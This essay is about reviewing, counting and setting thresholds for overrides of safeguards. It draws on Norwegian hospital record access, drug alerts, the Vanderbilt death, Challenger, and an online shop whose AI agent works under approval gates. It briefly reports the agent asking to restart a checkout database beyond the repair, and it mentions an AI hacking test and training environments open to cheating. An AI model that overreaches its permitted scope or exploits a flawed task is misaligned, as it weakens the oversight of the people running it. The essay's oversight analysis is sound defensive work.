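An outside auditor may not look at an override until months after it happened, so the organisation should review each use within days, while the people involved still remember it. It should also count the overrides, because even when each one is justified, their number can show that people have stopped treating them as exceptions. Hospitals have studied this for longer than AI companies because clinicians have been overriding computer safeguards for decades.

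### Exceptional access at Norwegian hospitals

Hospitals try to let staff open only the records of patients they are treating. But treatment is hard to predict, and a doctor who gets a call about a patient on another ward may find the record locked. Hystad's (2014) master's thesis, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, describes two ways around this in Norwegian record systems. With the general exception, staff usually pick a reason from a list, such as a phone call from the patient, and the record opens. The emergency override is meant for real emergencies and requires the user to type a reason.

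Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on such exceptions. They found that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptional. Checking the log for misuse was not feasible because it was huge and the recorded reasons were often standard phrases or uninformative.

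Rostad's later doctoral thesis covered one month at eight hospitals in central Norway. As Hystad summarises it, staff used the general exception 54,096 times, or 17% of all record openings, and the emergency override 67 times, or 0.07%. These percentages must be based on different totals, because 54,096 is about 800 times 67, while 17% is only about 240 times 0.07%. The two counts probably refer to patient records, which would put the total number of records at a little under 100,000. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) reports consistent figures, which seem to come from the same research, with exceptions involving about half of 100,000 patient records and about 45% of users.

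If so, the emergency override stayed as rare as its designers intended, but the milder exception became routine. A hospital that counted only emergency overrides would have found 67 exceptions and missed the other 54,000.

People also stopped thinking about the reasons they gave. Hystad cites a project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, where the general exception accounted for about 15% of all opened documents. A third of the heaviest users did not consciously choose a reason from the list. Asking staff to type a reason is not much better. In *Tilgang til og videreformidling av helseopplysninger*, Andresen (2011) notes that staff using the emergency override often typed a stock phrase such as "healthcare".

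Under the Norwegian guidance in *Fact sheet 14*, hospitals should follow up every access that staff grant themselves in this way as a breach of normal procedure. Eight hospitals could do that for 67 cases a month. According to Andresen, hospitals do not usually apply such a strict rule to the milder exception, which can be used so often that nobody can follow up the doubtful cases.

At Rikshospitalet, for example, staff looked up records more than a million times in October 2010. If 15% of those look-ups had used the exception, there would have been about 150,000 to check. At two minutes each, that is 5,000 hours of work, or a month's full-time work for more than 30 people. Magnussen and Stavik simulated the problem in a master's thesis and also concluded that a large hospital could not check its whole log, and that checking even a few per cent would be a very large job.

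Software can pick out the entries most worth reading. Hystad describes a pilot at Oslo University Hospital in which a program scored about 7.3 million look-ups by how far they departed from normal patterns. It gave 150 an especially high score, and the hospital passed 29 of those to department heads. Reading 150 entries is manageable, but the result does not show how much misuse the program missed. The program also cannot determine whether the other million exceptions should have been necessary.

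Rostad and Edsberg wanted to use the log for that second purpose. The informative reasons in it showed what people were trying to do, which gave the hospital a starting point for letting them do it without an exception. Rostad's thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concluded that access rules should follow the process of care. For example, if a surgeon refers a patient to a heart specialist, the referral could give the specialist access to the record.

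Magnussen and Stavik expected rules of this kind to reduce the problem. After Norwegian hospitals began to adopt them, Hystad surveyed staff and system managers who worked with them. Hystad found that extensive use of exceptions was still necessary and that hospitals still did not follow up the logs systematically. The study did not compare hospitals before and after the change, so the new rules may have helped somewhat, but they did not make exceptions rare. An organisation that changes its permissions therefore needs to count overrides again afterwards.

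### Drug alerts that clinicians override

When a doctor prescribes a drug by computer, the software may warn about an allergy, a dangerous combination or an excessive dose. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts.

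Such rates look alarming, but they are ambiguous in the same way as the 97% approval rate for coding agents. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, went further and had reviewers judge whether a sample of overrides was appropriate. Doctors in the study had overridden about 53% of 157,483 alerts, and the reviewers judged about 53% of the sampled overrides appropriate. The average hides a large difference between kinds of alert:

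| Alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% | about 6 |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% | about 69 |

Doctors overrode the allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often. They were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts, perhaps because records list old side effects as allergies or because the patient has since taken the drug safely. The hospital should therefore improve the allergy alert, which interrupts people for little benefit. The kidney alert was usually correct, so the hospital needs to find out why doctors ignored it. They may have developed a habit of clicking through all alerts because the allergy alerts were so rarely useful.

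Inappropriate overrides can cause harm. In a 2018 study of intensive care units, Wong and colleagues judged about 82% of 2,448 overrides of medication alerts appropriate. Actual or potential injuries from the drugs were about six times as common after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones. The most useful measure is therefore the number of inappropriate overrides, which reviewers can estimate only by reading a sample of cases.

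### The medication death at Vanderbilt

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, gave a 75-year-old patient the wrong drug, and the patient died. The federal agency that oversees Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, investigated the hospital in 2018. The state later prosecuted Vaught.

The patient was recovering from a brain bleed and needed a sedative before a scan. A doctor ordered Versed, and Vaught went to get it from a computerised medicine cabinet, which normally gives a nurse only the drugs that a pharmacist has approved for that patient. The cabinet listed the sedative under its generic name, midazolam. Vaught searched for the brand name, did not find it and switched to the override, which opened a much longer list of drugs. Vaught typed "VE" again and took the first result, vecuronium, which paralyses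 the muscles, including those used for breathing.

Several later chances to catch the mistake were also missed. Vecuronium comes as a powder that must be mixed with liquid, while Versed is already a liquid, and the vial carried a warning that it contained a paralysing agent. Nobody monitored the patient after the injection. In 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge imposed three years' probation.

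The two sides disagreed about how unusual the override was. Vaught told the state nursing board that nurses used overrides every day, that they could not get even a bag of fluids without one, and that the hospital had told them to use overrides during problems with a new records system. A Vanderbilt medication safety officer testified at trial that the cabinets had technical problems in 2017, but that the hospital had solved them weeks before the death. Both accounts could be true, because people may keep using a workaround after the original problem is fixed. A weekly count of overrides on the ward would help settle the question, but none seems to have been published.

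Even if overrides were routine, a nurse would still have to read the label. But the override itself would be poor evidence of recklessness, and punishing one nurse would leave every other patient on the ward at the same risk. The override was also much broader than it needed to be to get urgent drugs to patients quickly. A cabinet could release most drugs that way while keeping a separate check on the few that stop a patient from breathing.

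### Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Each joint contained two rubber O-rings, a primary one to hold back the gas and a secondary one in case the first failed.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan argues that NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, came to accept O-ring damage through years of ordinary engineering decisions. Vaughan found the same five steps again and again:

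1. Engineers saw a sign of danger. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that hot gas had eroded a primary ring, which the design did not allow for.
2. They formally acknowledged that the risk might be higher than they had thought.
3. They reviewed the evidence. Tests suggested that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal, and there was a second ring behind it.
4. They formally accepted the risk, with reasons that met the usual standards of their work.
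5. The shuttle flew and returned safely, and the flight became evidence for accepting the risk next time.

Each decision changed what counted as normal. At first the engineers expected no erosion. Later they expected some, within a safety margin, and when gas began to get past the primary ring, they relied more on the secondary one. According to Vaughan, they were following the rules, so a search for rule-breakers would have found very little.

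The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, documented how managers handled the most serious warning. In mid-1985, engineers found that a primary ring had failed to seal on a flight that April and that gas had also eroded the secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until the problem was fixed or somebody justified an exception. He waived it for each of the next six flights and again for Challenger's final flight.

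The most senior officials involved in the launch decision did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Five days before the accident, the tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy told the commission that this was a mistake. The commission concluded that the waivers appeared to have been made "at the expense of flight safety", and that no system had required all levels of management to consider them.

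Each waiver covered one flight and none outlasted its purpose, so automatic expiry would not have changed anything. But a person who counted the waivers would have seen seven in a row for the same unsolved problem.

### Schedule pressure and hindsight

Many people give a simpler explanation for the launch, which is that NASA was in a hurry. It flew nine shuttle missions in 1985 and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather, because the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F and the forecast was below freezing. NASA's managers challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers, and the Rogers Commission concluded that they did so to accommodate a major customer.

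Vaughan began the research expecting to find that managers had knowingly broken rules to keep to the schedule, but she changed her mind after reading the records. She accepts that the schedule pressure was real, but argues that it had become part of how everyone judged risk, and that the managers did not think they were risking lives to save time. NASA had already postponed this launch several times, including the day before, which is hard to explain if the schedule outweighed everything else.

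The commission's explanation seems stronger for the last evening, when engineers openly objected and managers in effect asked them to prove that the launch was unsafe. Vaughan's is stronger for the years before, when almost nobody objected to flying with damaged rings. The explanations also fit together, since a group that has accepted a problem for years will find it easier to accept again under pressure. Similarly, OpenAI's on-call staff needed a reason to stop the hacking test in June 2026, when they should have needed one to let it continue.

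A harder objection is that normalization of deviance is easy to see after a disaster. Organisations accept thousands of departures from their rules, and people rarely write about those that turn out well. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 found that NASA had waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Few of those waivers contributed to an accident, so a waiver by itself is a poor predictor of one.

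In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned the company in a memo that the O-ring problem could cause a catastrophe and loss of life. Managers underestimated the warning in the flight data because they looked only at flights with O-ring trouble, which had happened in both warm and cold weather. The Rogers Commission added the flights without trouble and found that all four launches below 65°F had shown damage or leaking gas, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones.

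These replies support the Challenger case better than the general theory. They show that a review at the time could have found the danger, but they do not give a way to tell a harmful exception from the thousands of harmless ones. A review procedure can avoid part of this difficulty by checking whether each exception still has a current justification, which does not require predicting an accident. More than 36% of NASA's waivers in 2003 had gone ten years without a review.

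### Reviewing each use

At the online shop, the head of operations reviews the Saturday night override on Monday. The engineer who asked for the override and the engineer who approved it should be there to answer questions, but neither should do the review.

The reviewer should first read only the request from 02:28 and decide whether it was reasonable given what the engineers knew. Only then should they read what happened next. Otherwise a good result will make a careless decision look wise, and a bad result will make a sensible one look foolish. The review might produce this record:

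| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Was it an emergency? | yes, 35% of payments were failing and the trigger is 20% |
| Was the override as narrow as the repair allowed? | yes, the second engineer had refused skip-all |
| Did the agent stay within it? | yes, but it used 63 of the 65 permitted restarts |
| Did the compensating safeguard work? | yes, the engineer checked two servers before the agent continued |
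| Is the safeguard working again? | yes, tested at 02:47 |
| Did anything almost go wrong? | the agent asked to restart the checkout database, and the second engineer refused |
| Why was an override necessary? | the approval service shares a database with the checkout |
| What will change? | the approval service gets its own database within two weeks; the second engineer is responsible |

The override went well, but the review still found two issues to address. As long as approvals depend on the checkout's database, they will fail in the outages where the agent most needs them. The request to restart the database also needs an explanation, because a restart could have interrupted payments that were still going through.

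The shop should compare these outages with similar ones in which nobody used an override. The managers failed to make this comparison before the Challenger launch. If repairs take about 20 minutes either way, the override saves very little time. Outages differ, so a handful of cases won't establish whether overrides speed up repairs, but a difference of hours would be obvious.

A review can also discourage people from using an override when they should. In one survey that Hystad cites, 5.1% of respondents said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the system would record it. In another, 14.7% agreed at least partly that the thought of the log had stopped them. An engineer who expects to be blamed may let the shop lose payments for an hour or, worse, suspend the safeguard without filling in the form. It helps if the reviewer starts with why the override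 was necessary and says so when the decision was right.

The shop should know how many reviews it has time for. At 45 minutes each, four a month take three hours, which the head of operations can probably find. Forty would take 30 hours, and reviewers would soon start signing off without checking properly. If there are more overrides than people can review properly, the shop should treat that as a fault and fix it before its log ends up like the hospitals'.

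### Fixing the safeguard, the permission or the conduct

One review can explain one override. To find out why overrides keep happening, the shop needs to count them by person, by team and by safeguard, since the same dozen uses can have quite different causes:

| Pattern over three months | Likely cause | What to fix first |
|---|---|---|
| Most engineers override the same safeguard | it breaks often or blocks useful work | the safeguard |
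| One team overrides it for the same routine task | the task needs a permission that the team or its agent lacks | the permission |
| One engineer overrides several safeguards more often than colleagues on similar shifts | habit, pressure or poor training | the conduct |
| Most uses come just before a release | the deadline leaves no time for approval | the release schedule |

The Norwegian logs best fit the second row, because so many people were using the exception for ordinary work. The allergy alerts fit the first row. At Vanderbilt, counting overrides by person and by ward could have shown whether Vaught used the override more than other nurses did.

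Override counts for each person should account for how much that person works. An engineer with six overrides in 12 night shifts has the same rate as one with two in four. With numbers this small, the shop should look at the individual cases before it talks to anybody about their conduct.

Changing a permission can immediately reduce the number of exceptions, but it can also weaken protection. A hospital could eliminate every exception by letting all staff open all records, but patients would have less privacy. If the shop's engineers keep overriding the approval step to restart one search server, the agent could get permission to restart only that server. As with any other increase in the agent's autonomy, the shop should base this decision on evidence that the agent does the task well, because past overrides show only that people wanted the agent to do it.

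### Setting a threshold

Some months will have more overrides than others by chance, so the shop needs to know how many should prompt a closer look. Suppose four a month is normal, and the uses are independent of each other. The chance of exactly *k* uses in a month then follows the Poisson distribution:

P(*k*) = e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / *k*!

Here e is about 2.718, and *k*! means *k* multiplied by every smaller whole number down to 1. Adding up the chances for zero to nine uses gives 99.2%, which leaves about 0.8% for ten or more. Lower thresholds produce more false alarms:

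| Threshold | Chance of reaching it in a normal month | A false alarm about every |
|---|---|---|
| 8 uses | 5.1% | 20 months |
| 9 uses | 2.1% | 4 years |
| 10 uses | 0.8% | 10 years |

One false alarm every ten years is very few, but a company that tracks 20 safeguards separately, each with four uses a month, would get about two a year. That is still reasonable, since a false alarm takes only an hour or two of somebody's time.

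With a threshold of ten, the shop may take months to notice a moderate increase. If the true average doubles to eight, the chance of reaching ten is only 28% in a given month and about 63% over three months. The shop could add a second rule, such as looking more closely after three straight months with seven or more uses. If the average were still four, the chance of this happening in any given three-month period would be only about 1 in 740.

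The weakest assumption is that overrides are independent. A bad outage can lead to five in one night, all with the same cause. The shop should count these as one event toward the threshold but still review each one. It should also investigate some uses no matter how few there are, such as an override of the safeguard on customer data.

A more serious weakness appears if the shop keeps updating its idea of normal. Suppose it recalculates the threshold every three months from the average of the previous three, keeping the chance of a false alarm below 1%. Suppose also that the average number of overrides rises by one every three months:

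| Time | Average uses per month | Updated threshold | Chance of an alarm that month | Chance with the threshold fixed at ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 10 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| After one year | 8 | 15 | 1.7% | 28% |
| After two years | 12 | 20 | 2.1% | 76% |

Overrides have tripled in two years, yet there is about a 60% chance that the updated threshold has raised no alarms. Each new quarter looks normal compared with the one before, much as each eroded O-ring looked normal compared with the last. A threshold fixed at ten would have had about an 85% chance of raising an alarm within the first year.

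The shop should therefore keep the original baseline and show it on every monthly report. A higher number is sometimes legitimate, for example when the shop now runs three times as many servers. Counting overrides per outage or per hundred servers accounts for some of this growth. If the baseline still has to change, the head of operations should sign the change and give the reason, since raising the threshold itself weakens a safeguard.

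Even a fixed threshold assumes that the starting level was acceptable. A hospital that began counting after its staff had already opened half of all records by exception would have found a stable number. Before the shop sets its baseline, somebody should read the overrides from a few typical months and decide how many were necessary.

### Checking the reviewers

Reviewers can become careless too. Those at Anthropic who wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks also had a heavy workload. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated settings for these tasks, faster than its systems could check them, and a person had to rule on every one that its automated monitors flagged. In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of those in use, for problems ranging from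 broken tasks to opportunities for cheating, and returned them to use only after someone had fixed them. Anthropic has not published how many warnings its reviewers dismissed wrongly or how many correctly, so it is unclear whether they were careless or overloaded.

Anthropic's two remedies address both possibilities. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, and it expects to work more closely with the people who own the environments to make the warnings more precise. The second remedy matters as much as the first, because applying stricter rules to imprecise warnings would mostly give reviewers more work.

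The shop could also have a second person recheck a random sample of approved overrides or dismissed alarms without seeing the first decision. If 5% of the decisions are wrong, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one wrong decision, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. The shop has only about four overrides a month, so the second person could recheck all of them once a quarter.
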